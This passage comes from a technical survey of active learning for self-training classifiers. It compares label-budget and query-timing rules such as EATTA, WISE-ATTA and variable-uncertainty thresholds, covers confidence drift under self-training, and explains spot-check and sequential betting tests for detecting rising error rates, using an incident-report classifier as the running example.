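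| Method | Labels | Error |
|---|---|---|
| ETA | None | 56.9% |
| Random choice, no balancing | 1 per batch | 60.6% |
| SimATTA | 3 per batch | 54.8% |
| HILTTA | 3 per batch | 53.7% |
| EATTA | 3 per batch | 51.9% |
| EATTA | 1 per batch | 53.8% |
| EATTA | 1 per 3 batches | 56.8% |
| EATTA | 1 per 5 batches | 59.0% |

With one label per batch, EATTA beats SimATTA and nearly ties with HILTTA, both of which use three. Wang and Ding write that EATTA beats HILTTA by 1.3 points here, but their table shows HILTTA ahead by 0.1. EATTA does better than HILTTA on ImageNet-R (51.5% against 52.6%, where lower is better) and worse on ImageNet-K, a set of sketches (64.3% against 63.3%). Overall, EATTA roughly matches HILTTA with a third of the labels, which is a considerable reduction.

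Labels don't guarantee an improvement. Random queries without balancing made the network perform worse than ETA, which uses no labels. EATTA's advantage over ETA disappears at one label per three batches, or about 0.5% of the images. The incident classifier's budget of 1% lies between that level and the 1.6% at which EATTA clearly helps.

Most of the gain comes from balancing the losses. In a separate test of EATTA's parts, random choice without balancing had an error of 59.6%. Choosing images by their sensitivity to noise lowered it to 58.6%, while balancing alone lowered it to 55.6%. With balancing and averaged weights in place, random choice reached 54.7%, so EATTA's selection rule added only 0.9 points. That is a small margin. Huzaifa and colleagues give EATTA's error as 54.6% instead of 53.8%, which would make it almost equal to random choice. (Their own rule, which queries the image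 whose prediction has been changing most, reached 53.3%.)

### Confident mistakes

All of these scores miss inputs on which the model is confidently wrong, such as the later "coupling alarm" reports in the previous section.

A committee helps only if its members make different mistakes. Models that train on the same pseudo-labels tend to learn the same errors. If a regulator redefines "staff error", every model trained on the old definition will give the old answer with high confidence.

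Some methods allow for the possibility that a confident model has had little training on similar inputs. One that Cacciarelli and Kulahci describe applies to linear classifiers with two classes, for which the margin m is a score that is positive for one class and negative for the other. The method estimates the variance ν of that score, which is large when the model has had little training on similar inputs, and computes

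ρ = |m| − η / [2(1/ν + 1/γ)]

where η and γ are constants. If ρ is zero or less, it always queries. With η = 2, γ = 1 and a score of 0.8, an input of a familiar kind (ν = 0.1) has ρ = 0.71 and will probably go unqueried. An unfamiliar one (ν = 9) has ρ = −0.1 and gets a label despite the same apparent confidence. This catches overconfidence on new kinds of input, but not on familiar inputs whose correct answer has changed. If the variance also shrank with every pseudo-label, the protection would wear off as the model trained on its own mistakes.

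### How self-training changes a language model's confidence

*Temperature, Not Knowledge* (Sumit, Jahan and Sadeque, 2026) measures how repeated self-training affects a model's confidence. For five rounds, the researchers had Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, answer 3,000 factual questions and trained it on its own answers. After each round, they tested it on 600 separate multiple-choice questions.

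The original model was right 57.3% of the time, but its average confidence was 96.3%. Before comparing rounds, Sumit and colleagues corrected this overconfidence by dividing the model's raw scores by a constant, the temperature, which flattens the probabilities, and they kept the same constant for later rounds. After five rounds, accuracy fell only slightly, to 56.7%. The chance that a right answer had higher confidence than a wrong one also hardly changed, going from 71.1% to 70.4%. But even with this correction, average confidence exceeded accuracy by 4.9 points after the five rounds.

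A fixed threshold would therefore lead to fewer queries after each round, even though the answers had not improved. A rule that queries each day's 100 least confident answers would be less affected by a general rise in confidence, since the ranking stays mostly the same. But the ranking got worse at the top. Accuracy on the fifth of the questions where the model was most confident fell from 86.7% to 80.0%, so a rule that skips those 120 questions now misses 24 mistakes instead of 16.

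Self-training doesn't have to raise confidence. Suppose a model gives one answer a probability of 0.7 and another 0.3, and trains on answers drawn at random with those probabilities. The update pushes the first answer up with a strength of 0.3 seven times in ten and down with a strength of 0.7 three times in ten, so the pushes cancel out on average. A classifier that always trains on its top answer only pushes that answer up, so its confidence rises.

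Two features of the language model's training upset the balance. It used each answer twice, which pulled the model towards that answer, and it excluded unlikely words when generating answers. Using each answer once removed most of the decline in the entropy of the model's answers. When Sumit and colleagues removed both features, entropy stayed flat, but they ran that version only once.

They also tested several remedies. In the next table, a positive gap means overconfidence. The last column gives the chance that a right answer had higher confidence than a wrong one.

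| Training | Confidence minus accuracy | Right answer ranked higher |
|---|---|---|
| Standard self-training | +4.9 points | 70.4% |
| Each answer used once | −1.7 | 72.7% |
| Reward for higher entropy | 0.0 | 71.5% |
| Skipping words already predicted confidently | −1.9 | 71.4% |
| Less weight on confident words (focal loss) | −13.2 | 74.2% |
| Two answers per question | −6.9 | 74.2% |
| Half the answers replaced with true ones | −19.0 | 72.0% |

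The first three remedies keep average confidence close to accuracy, but they improve the ranking by too little to distinguish from noise. Focal loss and two answers per question improve the ranking but leave the model underconfident. True answers, the standard defence against model collapse, make it the most underconfident. Training only on the model's more confident answers left it 4.6 points overconfident, while training on a random half of the answers left it 0.3 points underconfident. This comparison also comes from a single run.

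Underconfidence is easier to repair than a poor ranking. Sumit and colleagues repaired it without new labels by resetting the temperature after each round so that the model's average entropy on the test questions matched that of the corrected original. For focal loss, this reduced the calibration error, the gap between confidence and accuracy, from 0.147 to 0.094. Resetting the temperature with true labels gave 0.091. Focal loss kept its ranking advantage after the correction, so using the two together repaired both the underconfidence and the poor ranking.

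The method is riskier when the inputs change over time. Sumit and colleagues used the same 600 questions every round, so the right level of entropy stayed roughly constant. If the inputs become harder, entropy should rise, and forcing it back to its old level would hide the model's uncertainty when labels are most needed. They also compared the remedies on only one small model, with three runs per remedy.

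### Why some queries have to be random

A confident mistake looks the same as a confident correct answer, so the only way to find it is to check some confident predictions. In *Streaming Active Deep Forest for Evolving Data Stream Classification*, Luong, Nguyen and Liew (2020) add such checks to an uncertainty-based rule to detect changes far from the decision boundary.

Their method works only when the operator can label more than half of the inputs. When a prediction is confident, it queries with probability 2 × (B − 0.5), where B is the fraction of inputs that the operator can label. At B = 0.7, it queries 40% of confident predictions. At B = 0.5 or below, it queries none of them, so an organisation that labels 1% of its reports would make no random queries.

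Other rules give every input some chance of being queried. For a two-class linear classifier, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues proposed in 2004 to query each input with probability b/(b + |m|), where b is a constant and |m| grows with distance from the boundary. Cacciarelli and Kulahci compare this rule with a later one that uses e^(−γ|m|). With both constants set to 1, the first rule queries 91% of inputs at |m| = 0.1 and the second queries 90%. At |m| = 10, the first queries 9% and the second about one in 22,000. The second rule would probably miss a changed region that far from the boundary. The first would find it sooner, but if most inputs in the stream were far from the boundary, it would also use most of its labels there.

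A simple alternative is to reserve part of the labeling budget for random queries. Suppose the experts use 80 of their 100 daily labels on doubtful reports and 20 on random ones. In the earlier example, 40% of the most doubtful reports were wrong, compared with 10% overall. The experts would find about two mistakes in the 20 random reports, compared with about eight in 20 more doubtful ones, so they would correct about six fewer mistakes a day.

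Suppose the regulator's new definition makes the classifier confidently wrong on 200 reports a day, or 2% of the stream. Queries based on uncertainty would find none of them. A random query has a 2% chance of finding one, so the first case takes 50 random labels on average, or two and a half days at 20 a day. By then the classifier has misfiled about 500 reports. With only five random labels a day, it takes ten days on average, and about 2,000 reports are misfiled. One case doesn't prove that a definition has changed, but it gives the experts a reason to investigate.

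The six lost corrections may overstate the drawback of the reserve, because finding more mistakes doesn't always improve the model more. In Wang and Ding's test on ImageNet-C, labeling randomly chosen inputs led to an error five to seven points lower than labeling inputs chosen by confidence, margin or entropy.

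## Setting the threshold and spreading a label budget over time

An uncertainty score ranks reports, but a trigger also needs a cut-off. The right cut-off depends on what a label costs and what else the experts could be labelling.

### What a label is worth

In principle, a system should make a query when

expected future loss without the label − expected future loss with it > cost of the label

If we invent prices for the incident reports, an expert's reading might cost €4 and a misfiled report €10. If a label only corrected its own report, it would save €10 times the probability that the classifier is wrong. This exceeds €4 when that probability is above 0.4, so the experts should see every report with a top probability below 0.6.

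A label can also prevent later mistakes. If p is the top probability and n is the number of similar mistakes that a correction would prevent, the label is worth (1 − p) × (1 + n) × €10.

| Report | Top probability | Later mistakes prevented if it is wrong | Value of a label | Query? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First "coupling alarm" report | 0.55 | 9 | €45.00 | Yes |
| Report of a common kind | 0.95 | 9 | €5.00 | Yes |
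| One-off report | 0.65 | 0 | €3.50 | No |

The price rule selects the second report over the third, which a confidence threshold would never do, because many more reports like the second are coming.

In practice, n is hard to estimate. Cacciarelli and Kulahci list a family of methods that estimate future error directly, but for every candidate input, these methods must work out how each possible answer would change the model. The probability p is also unreliable in a model that trains on its own predictions. Most practical rules therefore compare an uncertainty score with a threshold and are designed mainly around adjusting that threshold.

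A fixed budget can raise the effective price of a label. If 400 reports a day are worth more than €4 but the experts can read only 100, labeling one report means leaving another unlabeled. The effective price is then the value of the hundredth-best report, which might be €12. Nobody knows that figure until the day is over, but a single-pass system has to decide on each report as it arrives. Cacciarelli and Kulahci compare this to the secretary problem, a puzzle in which a manager has to accept or reject each applicant at the interview, before seeing the rest.

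### A threshold that depends on cost and experience

Cai and Kandasamy (2023), in *Active Cost-aware Labeling of Streaming Data*, derive a threshold for a simple case. Inputs belong to K types, and the learner predicts the average label of each type, a number between 0 and 1. For incident reports, the types could be machines and the label a severity score. The total loss over T inputs is

B × (number of labels) + sum of the prediction errors

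where B is the cost of a label relative to a prediction error of 1. When an input arrives, the algorithm makes a query if

uncertainty about the type's average > (B/M)^(1/3)

Here M is the number of inputs of that type seen so far, labelled or not. The uncertainty is half the width of a confidence interval and is roughly proportional to 1/√N after N labels.

The threshold rises with B, so the algorithm asks for fewer labels when they cost more. It falls as M grows, because a poor estimate does more damage for a type that keeps coming up. The algorithm uses only the count so far, so it doesn't need to know how many inputs are still to come. With B = 10 and an uncertainty of exactly 1/√N, the rule works out as follows.

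| Inputs of this type so far | Threshold | Labels needed to reach it | Share labelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 0.50 | 4 | 5% |
| 10,000 | 0.10 | 100 | 1% |
| 80,000 | 0.05 | 400 | 0.5% |

If labels were eight times as expensive, the threshold at 10,000 inputs would double to 0.20 and 25 labels would be enough.

Cai and Kandasamy prove that the total loss grows no faster than B^(1/3) K^(1/3) T^(2/3), apart from logarithmic factors. They also prove that no algorithm can improve on this rate in the worst case, which is an even mix of types. For 10,000 inputs spread evenly over ten types, K^(1/3) T^(2/3) is 1,000. If all the inputs belong to one type, the corresponding figure is 464.

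They also tested a version for continuous inputs on voice recordings from people with Parkinson's disease and on supernova data. Its average loss was about 27% lower than the next best baseline's on the voice recordings and about 57% lower on the supernova data. These were small tests, with around 200 inputs each. One of the baselines was the variable-uncertainty rule described below. The original rule labels inputs whose *confidence* is below a threshold, but Cai and Kandasamy describe it as labelling inputs whose *uncertainty* is below the threshold. If they ran it that way, it labelled the wrong inputs, so the comparison isn't informative about the original rule.

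The proof allows the mix of types to change in any way, so it covers the arrival of a new machine, whose uncertainty starts at infinity and whose first report therefore gets a label. But the proof assumes that each type's true average stays the same. Suppose a new definition changes the scores for a machine with 10,000 reports and 100 labels. The prediction averages all the labels, so the new ones won't have equal weight until there are 100 of them. The rule above would spread those labels over the next 18,000 reports.

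### Calling an expert or guessing without feedback

*Minimizing Human Intervention in Online Classification* (Réveillard, Saketos and colleagues, 2025) studies a question-answering system that starts with no labels. A language model turns each question into an embedding, a list of d numbers that places it as a point in space. The system then either calls an expert, who is always right, or guesses and never learns whether it was correct.

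In their experiments, a correct guess earned 1 point, an expert call lost 1 and a wrong guess lost 10. A guess that is right with probability p earns 11p − 10 points on average, which is better than the −1 for an expert call when p is above 9/11, or about 82%. Early on, it makes sense to call the expert even at higher confidence, because the system learns only from the expert's answers.

Their most cautious algorithm, the Conservative Hull-based Classifier (CHC), works like this:

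1. For each label, it keeps the questions to which the expert gave that label.
2. It considers the convex hull of those points, which in two dimensions is the shape of a rubber band stretched around them.
3. If a new question falls inside a hull, it gives that hull's label. Otherwise it calls the expert.

CHC never predicts a wrong label if each label's region is convex, meaning that a straight line between any two points in the region stays inside it. Its only loss then comes from expert calls. In one dimension, with N labels, the expected number of calls over T questions is at most 2N ln(T + 1). For three labels, the bound is about 55 calls for 10,000 questions and 69 for 100,000. Réveillard and colleagues prove that no algorithm can do better by more than a constant factor.

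Regret measures how far a system falls short of one that knows every answer without asking for labels. In d dimensions, CHC's regret over T questions grows like (ln T)^d if the questions are spread over the whole space with no region too crowded or too empty. This bound becomes useful only when the number of questions is exponential in d. At d = 20, e^d is 485 million, and the embeddings in the CHC experiments had between 784 and 4,096 dimensions.

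For shorter streams, a simpler method calls the expert on every question until it can estimate the centre of each label's cluster. After that, it always picks the label whose centre is nearest. Its regret is proportional to N ln N when T is at most e^d, the clusters are far apart and the labels are equally common.

A third algorithm, GHC, is a compromise. It guesses when the distance to the nearest hull is at most τ times the distance to the next nearest. If those distances are 0.3 and 0.5, it guesses if τ is 0.7 and calls the expert if τ is 0.5. On Quora questions in 1,103 groups, GHC had lower regret than the other methods, including one that called the expert whenever its confidence margin was small. However, GHC has no proven bound, and the comparison used the best τ from a range of values, whereas an operator would have to choose τ in advance.

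All the guarantees assume that questions are drawn independently from one fixed distribution. Otherwise, an adversary could keep placing the next question halfway between the closest known points of two labels. The system would then have to call the expert nearly every time or accept a constant risk of error, so its regret would grow in proportion to T.

Distribution shift is rarely that adversarial, but CHC can also fail when the correct answers change. If a regulator moves the boundary between two categories, some of the reclassified reports will still lie inside an old hull, and CHC will give them the old label without ever asking the expert about them.

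### How a fixed threshold fails

A threshold of 0.6 might suit the incident classifier when the operator sets it, because 100 of the day's 10,000 reports have a top probability below 0.6 and the experts can label 100 reports a day. Then the organisation buys a new machine, which soon accounts for 1,000 reports a day. If half of these also fall below the threshold, the trigger produces about 600 queries a day. If reports arrive evenly around the clock, the experts' 100 labels run out after about four hours, and reports that arrive later in the day get none.

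Later the opposite happens, because self-training raises the classifier's confidence until the trigger stops firing, as it would after the first "coupling alarm" report. Cacciarelli and Kulahci warn that a shift can also change the scale of the score. A fixed confidence cut-off can't guarantee any particular number of queries, because the distribution of confidence keeps changing.

### The variable-uncertainty rule

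Zliobaite and colleagues proposed letting the threshold move with the stream. Their variable-uncertainty rule starts with a threshold θ of 1 and a small step s, and does the following for each input:

1. If recent spending has reached the budget, it makes no query and leaves θ alone.
2. Otherwise, if the top-class confidence is below θ, it makes a query and multiplies θ by 1 − s.
3. If the confidence is θ or higher, it makes no query and multiplies θ by 1 + s.

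An open-source implementation, scikit-activeml's *VariableUncertaintyBudgetManager*, sets s to 0.01 by default and estimates spending over the last 100 inputs.

Suppose θ is 0.6 and the classifier's confidence rises to 0.95 on every prediction. A fixed threshold would never trigger another query. Here, θ rises by 1% with each report the model doesn't query, so it exceeds 0.95 after 47 reports. A burst of uncertain reports lowers θ, while the budget check limits how many of them the experts receive.

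With a small budget, though, the rule isn't very selective. The upward and downward steps cancel out when it queries about half of the inputs that reach step 2, so θ settles near the median confidence. At a budget of 1%, step 1 blocks most reports. When the budget allows another query, the rule queries roughly the first report with below-median confidence, although the aim was presumably to find the 1% with the lowest confidence. This may do little harm, given how well random choice did in Wang and Ding's test.

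The rule still misses confident mistakes, because it only compares the model's confidence with θ. The randomised version, as scikit-activeml's source code describes it, multiplies θ for each input by a random number from a normal distribution with a mean of 1. If θ is 0.6 and the standard deviation is 0.3, a prediction at 0.99 has about a 1.5% chance of falling below the randomised threshold. A related strategy combines the moving threshold with purely random queries, which scikit-activeml's *SplitBudgetManager* makes with a probability of 10% by default.

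Both versions keep the budget constant. *Dynamic budget allocation for sparsely labeled drifting data streams* (Aguiar and Cano, 2024) describes a method that instead raises it for a set period after detecting a shift. This provides more labels when they are likely to be most useful, but the experts need spare capacity at short notice, and the system first has to detect the shift.

### WISE-ATTA

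The rules above decide on one input at a time. WISE-ATTA, the method of Huzaifa and colleagues, first decides whether a batch deserves a label and then picks one input from it. The operator sets a target rate r, the share of batches that should receive a label. For each batch t, the method does the following:

1. It counts the confident predictions in the batch, meaning those with an entropy below 0.4 ln C, where C is the number of classes.
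2. It computes the budget debt, d = rt − u, where u is the number of labels used so far. The debt is positive if spending is behind schedule and negative if it is ahead.
3. It sets an effective rate of r + d/H, kept between 0 and 1. The constant H controls how quickly the method corrects a debt.
4. It compares the count with those of up to 250 recent batches. If the count is in the top share given by the effective rate, the batch gets a label.
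5. In a chosen batch, it queries the input whose prediction differs most from that of a slow-moving copy of the model.
6. It updates the model, using the expert's label if there is one, and then updates the copy.

With three incident categories, the entropy cut-off in step 1 is 0.44. A prediction with probabilities of 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05 therefore counts as confident, but one with 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10 does not.

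For example, with r = 0.2 and H = 50, the schedule allows 20 labels after 100 batches. If the method has used only 12, the debt is 8 and the effective rate is 0.2 + 8/50 = 0.36. The threshold is then the 64th percentile of recent counts, compared with the 80th when labeling is on schedule. If the method has used 28 labels, the debt is −8, the effective rate drops to 0.04 and the threshold rises to the 96th percentile.

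WISE-ATTA overrides the first of these cases by forcing a query whenever the debt exceeds a slack parameter, which is 1 by default. A debt of 8 could build up only with a slack of 8 or more. At the default setting, the method can run well ahead of schedule but can't fall behind by much more than one label. Huzaifa and colleagues report that the slack improved the average error from 64.58% to 64.56%, which is too small a difference to matter.

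For step 5, the copy's parameters are 0.9 times their old value plus 0.1 times the current model's. It therefore shows roughly where the model stood several batches ago. The score is the distance between the two predictions:

change = √[(p₁ − p̄₁)² + … + (p_C − p̄_C)²]

where p₁ to p_C are the model's probabilities and p̄₁ to p̄_C are the copy's. The table applies it to three reports.

| Report | Current model | Slow-moving copy | Change |
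|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | 0.36, 0.33, 0.31 | 0.35, 0.34, 0.31 | 0.01 |
| Clear | 0.97, 0.02, 0.01 | 0.95, 0.03, 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Still changing | 0.60, 0.30, 0.10 | 0.40, 0.45, 0.15 | 0.25 |

An entropy rule would choose the ambiguous report. WISE-ATTA chooses the third, on the reasoning that a label has the most effect where the model is still adjusting. On ImageNet-R, Huzaifa and colleagues found that the model had hardly adjusted on the images with the highest entropy, which fits the idea that those images were simply hard to read.

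The score may also detect some confident mistakes while the model is still learning them. After five wrong updates in the "coupling alarm" example, the classifier gives equipment fault a probability of 0.75, but a copy updated in the same way gives it 0.61, and the score would reflect that difference. However, it would do the same if the classifier were learning the right answer, and the difference disappears once the classifier has finished learning the mistake.

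### How much timing adds

Huzaifa and colleagues tested the timing separately by keeping the choice of image the same and changing only which batches received a label. The next table compares their results on ImageNet-C with those of ETA, the best of their label-free methods.

| Labels per batch | Timing | Error with no reset | Error with a reset at each new corruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (ETA) | – | 56.9% | 52.0% |
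| 0.5 | Evenly spaced | 54.9% | 53.8% |
| 0.5 | Random | 54.9% | 53.6% |
| 0.5 | Paced by WISE-ATTA | 54.2% | 52.3% |
| 1 | Every batch | 53.3% | 51.6% |

Without resets, pacing lowered the error by 0.7 points compared with even spacing. The gain was small, but it appeared on all 15 corruptions. Labelling every batch would have lowered the error by 1.6 points, so pacing achieved a little under half of that improvement without extra labels. Even spacing already had an error 2 points lower than ETA's.

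With resets, pacing gained 1.5 points over even spacing, but ETA, which used no labels, still had a slightly lower error. Half a label per batch comes to nearly 5,900 labels over the benchmark. If an operator can reset the model at the right moments, a better label-free update may help more than all those labels.

The timing of label requests mattered more when labels were scarcer. With one label per five batches, pacing gave an average error of 55.7%, compared with 58.0% for even spacing, across ImageNet-R and ImageNet-K and two networks.

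Even then, roughly two thirds to three quarters of the improvement came from having labels at all, rather than from pacing them. On ImageNet-R, ResNet-50's error was 58.0% with no labels, 55.0% with evenly spaced labels and 53.4% to 53.9% with pacing, depending on the experiment. For a vision transformer (a newer kind of image classifier) on ImageNet-K, the figures were 66.8%, 60.8% and 58.7% to 59.1%.

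These figures make labels look more valuable than they would be to an operator who already had a good label-free method. Without labels, ETA reached 54.0% in the first case and 59.4% in the second, close to WISE-ATTA with paced labels and better than WISE-ATTA with evenly spaced labels.

The benefit of extra labels also levels off. Across the budgets tested on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-K, the steepest improvement came between no labels and one label per five batches. With labels for 60% of batches, WISE-ATTA did almost as well as with labels for all of them. Even and random spacing gave similar results throughout, so an operator gains little from spacing labels evenly rather than randomly.

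### Early labels and confident batches

Huzaifa and colleagues also recorded when the queries occurred. On ImageNet-K, queries were most frequent at the start and became steadily rarer. On ImageNet-R, they peaked between about 10% and 40% of the way through. Huzaifa and colleagues consider this timing desirable because a label helps most when the model has just encountered a new shift.

However, the pattern comes partly from the design, because a method that can run ahead of schedule but not behind it tends to use its labels early. Entropy minimisation probably contributes too. It makes predictions more confident over time, so early in the stream a new batch often has a higher count than the batches before it.

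Asking for a label when a batch has many confident predictions goes against the usual advice to ask when the model is uncertain. The argument for it is that each label leads to one update, which is more reliable when the model already handles most of the batch well. In a batch full of uncertain predictions, the update may be mostly noise. There is some support for this in the results over the same two datasets and two networks, where the count of confident predictions led to an average error of 54.5%. Ranking batches by their average entropy led to 55.4%, about the same as even spacing.

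But the signal can work against asking early in a shift. ImageNet-R and ImageNet-K each contain a single shift, present from the first batch. If a new shift arrives mid-stream, confidence usually drops, and the new counts are low compared with those from before the shift. Suppose WISE-ATTA has used 28 labels after 100 batches at r = 0.2, and a new machine then makes the classifier less confident. It could go 45 batches, or 2,880 reports at 64 per batch, without a query before the slack rule forces one. The problem can't be severe on ImageNet-C, where pacing still helped even though the corruption changes 14 times, but labels there were more frequent and each corruption lasted for nearly 800 batches.

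Extreme confidence causes the opposite problem. If all 64 predictions in every batch are confident, every count is 64 and so is every percentile of the recent counts. WISE-ATTA selects any batch whose count is at or above the threshold, so it would query every batch, however far ahead of schedule it was. A collapsed model could produce these counts. An operator would therefore need a separate hard limit on label use, such as the check in step 1 of the variable-uncertainty rule.

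## Using spot checks to detect a rise in the error rate

The number of queries a system makes is a poor guide to how often its model is wrong, because an overconfident model makes too few and a collapsed one may make far too many. An operator has to measure the error rate with spot checks, and what the result means depends on how the system picks the reports to check.

### Why labels chosen for training mislead

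Suppose the experts label 100 reports a day, with 80 chosen at random from the 1,000 most doubtful and 20 chosen at random from the other 9,000. The classifier is wrong on 300 of the doubtful reports and 700 of the rest, or 10% overall. The experts find 24 mistakes in the first group and 2 in the second, or 26% of the reports they label. This is far above the classifier's actual error rate because doubtful reports make up 80% of the labeled reports but only 10% of the stream.

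Inverse-probability weighting corrects this by counting each mistake as many times as there are reports it stands for. If the system checks report i with probability π_i, then

estimated error rate = (sum of 1/π_i over the mistakes found) / (number of reports)

The system checks each doubtful report with a probability of 8% and one in 450 of the others. Each mistake it finds therefore counts as 12.5 mistakes if the report was doubtful and 450 if it wasn't. It found 24 mistakes in doubtful reports and 2 in the others, so the estimated error rate is (24 × 12.5 + 2 × 450)/10,000, or 12%.

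This estimate is right on average but noisy. If the experts had found one mistake in the larger group instead of two, the estimate would have been 7.5%. Its standard error is 5.4 percentage points, compared with 3 points for 100 labels chosen completely at random. Weighting also works only if every report has some chance of being checked. If a rule always picks the 100 most doubtful reports, the others are never checked, and weighting can't correct the estimate.

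Sfyraki and Wang (2026), in *Revisiting Active Sequential Prediction-Powered Mean Estimation*, study a version of this correction that also uses predictions. Their aim is to estimate an average label, but the formula works equally well for an error rate. Each report contributes

g = f + (z − f) × ξ/π

where f is a predicted probability that the classifier is wrong, z is 1 if it really is wrong and 0 if not, ξ is 1 if an expert checks the report and 0 otherwise, and π is the probability of a check. The estimate is the average of g over all reports. Take reports with f = 0.2 and π = 0.1 on which the classifier is in fact wrong 40% of the time. An unchecked report contributes 0.2. A checked one contributes 8.2 if the classifier was wrong and −1.8 if it was right. These average out at 0.4, the true rate, even though the prediction was only half of that. The correction works for any f, including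 one that keeps learning, as long as f depends only on earlier data.

Sfyraki and Wang found that checking every input with the same probability gave confidence intervals about as narrow as checking more often when the model was uncertain, and sometimes slightly narrower. They tested this on a post-election survey, politeness ratings, wine reviews and a synthetic dataset. Equal-probability checks are also simpler, because they need no weights.

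### How many checks an estimate takes

With random checks, the number of labels needed to estimate an error rate p to within d, at 95% confidence, is about

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / d²

Estimating an error rate of 5% with a margin of one percentage point requires 1,825 labels, however long the stream is. The experts, who label 100 items a day, would need 18 days if all of those labels were random checks, and three months if only 20 a day were. A self-updating model may have changed many times by then. If the error rate is 10%, a single day's 100 random checks give an estimate with a margin of about six percentage points.

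Random checks are least efficient when mistakes are rare, since 100 checks at an error rate of 1% find one mistake on average. Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026), in *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, combine two older remedies for a batch of predictions:

1. They split the batch into groups, for example by predicted class, and allot labels to each group in proportion to its size. This is stratification.
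2. Within each group, they draw inputs at random but favour those on which the model is less certain. This is importance sampling.
3. They weight each mistake to undo the favouring, average within each group, and combine the averages according to group size.

The next table shows how many random labels one label was worth under each design. A value below 1 means random checks did better.

| Dataset | Error rate | Labels | Stratification alone | Importance sampling alone | Both |
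|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company data from Amazon | 0.4% | 500 | 2.6 | 4.2 | 6.3 |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 1.0% | 100 | 0.95 | 7.8 | 9.0 |
| Breast cancer | 2.5% | 50 | 1.2 | 0.92 | 1.65 |
| Digits (a smaller set) | 3.8% | 80 | – | 3.4 | 2.2 |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 18.8% | 750 | 1.2 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Credit default | 18.9% | 500 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 1.4 |

The largest gains came where mistakes were rarest, which may be why Sfyraki and Wang saw no such benefit in their surveys and ratings. For the incident classifier, with an error rate of 10%, the gain would probably be less than a doubling. These results were also selected from a wider range of settings, and an operator would have to choose a setting before seeing any labels. Importance sampling seldom picks confident mistakes, and when it does, they get such large weights that a single one can distort the estimate.

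### A test that allows constant checking

Often an operator only needs to know whether the error rate has passed a limit, which takes fewer labels than estimating it precisely. An ordinary 95% confidence interval is unreliable for this if the operator recomputes it after every label and raises the alarm the first time it lies entirely above the limit. Each check adds another chance of a false alarm, and with enough checks a false alarm becomes almost certain, even if the true error rate is exactly at the limit.

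A sequential test avoids this. Timans, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift*, treat monitoring as a series of bets against the claim that the error rate is within the limit. The bettor starts with €1, and after each check the money is multiplied by

1 + λ(L − τ)

where L is 1 if the classifier was wrong and 0 if it was right, τ is the tolerated error rate, and λ is the size of the bet, between 0 and 1/τ. With a limit of 10% and λ = 1.11, the money doubles after every mistake and shrinks by a ninth after every correct answer. Three mistakes in ten checks would turn €1 into €3.51.

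If the true error rate is 10%, this is a fair game, because 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 8/9 = 1. Below 10%, the bettor loses on average. In either case, the chance that €1 ever grows to €A is at most 1/A. Otherwise, a bettor who stopped on reaching €A would make a profit on average. The operator can therefore check the total after every label and raise the alarm at €20, and the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5%. If the error rate is really 20%, the money grows by about 4.5% per check and takes about 67 checks to reach €20.

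The checks have to be random, or the bets have to include the weights described above. If the operator bet without those weights on labels from the most doubtful reports, where the classifier is wrong 30% of the time, the money would reach €20 after about 24 labels, even though the overall error rate was still at the limit.

The test also reacts slowly when a model works well for a long time before it gets worse. At an error rate of 5%, the bettor's €1 shrinks to less than a tenth of a cent after 100 checks, and the model would have to make many mistakes for the bettor to win that back. The usual solution is to start again with €1 whenever the money falls below €1. But every restart gives the test another chance to reach €A by luck, so the guarantee covers only a limited period. The chance of a false alarm within the first m reports is at most m/A. A long-running system therefore needs a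 large A. At 10,000 reports a day, A = 10^10 keeps the chance of a false alarm in the first year below 0.04%.

### The shortest possible delay

In November 2026, Cao (2026), in *The First-Order Value of Free Covariates in Budgeted Risk Monitoring*, proved a limit on how quickly any rule can detect a rise if it decides when to ask for labels using only the labels it has already seen. To leading order,

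delay ≥ log A / h(r) + 1/b

The symbols mean the following:

- The delay is the expected number of reports between the rise and the alarm, if the rise comes at the worst moment for the rule.
- A sets how rare false alarms must be, with a probability of at most m/A within m reports. The logarithm is natural.
- r is the error rate after the rise, and τ, as before, is the tolerated rate.
- h(r) = r log(r/τ) + (1 − r) log((1 − r)/(1 − τ)) is the most evidence that one label can provide on average. It equals the average growth in the logarithm of the bettor's money under the best choice of λ.
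- b is the share of reports that the rule may label while the model is working normally.

The two terms come from two successive delays. A rule that checks every hundredth report gets no information between checks, so if the error rate rises just after one check, the rule can't detect the rise before the next. Cao shows that no way of varying the gaps removes this wait of about 1/b. After the wait, the rule still needs evidence from log A / h(r) reports, even if it labels every one.

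For a limit of 10%, a true error rate of 20%, b = 1% and A = 10^10, h(r) is 0.0444 and log A is 23.03. Gathering the evidence takes about 23.03 / 0.0444 ≈ 519 reports and the wait adds 100, so the bound is about 619 reports. This figure is approximate because the theorem omits smaller terms and doesn't fully specify their size. At b = 1%, 10^10 is the smallest A that this form of the theorem covers.

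A delay near 619 reports is possible only because b limits labelling only before the rise. Once a rule has some evidence of a rise, it may label every report. A rule that keeps checking a constant 1% also needs about 519 labels, but collecting them takes about 51,900 reports. For the incident classifier, a delay of 619 reports lasts an hour and a half, with about 120 reports misfiled, while a delay of 51,900 lasts just over five days, with about 10,400 misfiled. The experts can't read 519 reports in an hour and a half, so their capacity would determine the real delay. If only 20 of their daily labels were random checks, detecting the rise at a constant checking rate would take 26 days. Accepting more false alarms, with A = 10^8, would shorten this only to 21 days.

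Nobody knows whether any rule can reach the bound. Cao tried 12 rules that label more when they find evidence of a rise, using a synthetic test in which the error rate rose from 7% to 14% and the limit was 10%. The fastest took 4,692 reports to detect the rise at the largest budget and 20,601 at the smallest. The extra delay compared with labelling everything was 33 to 39 times 1/b, whereas the bound requires only 1/b.

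The bound also depends on how the operator limits false alarms. An operator should limit the probability of a false alarm within a given period, because a useless rule can meet a requirement on the average time before one and still avoid the bound's 1/b term. Cao describes a rule that raises the alarm immediately, without labelling anything, in 99% of deployments. In the other 1%, it labels every report and applies a very strict test. On average it labels 1% of reports, and the strict runs last so long that the average time to a false alarm is as long as required.

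### Using the inputs to decide when to check

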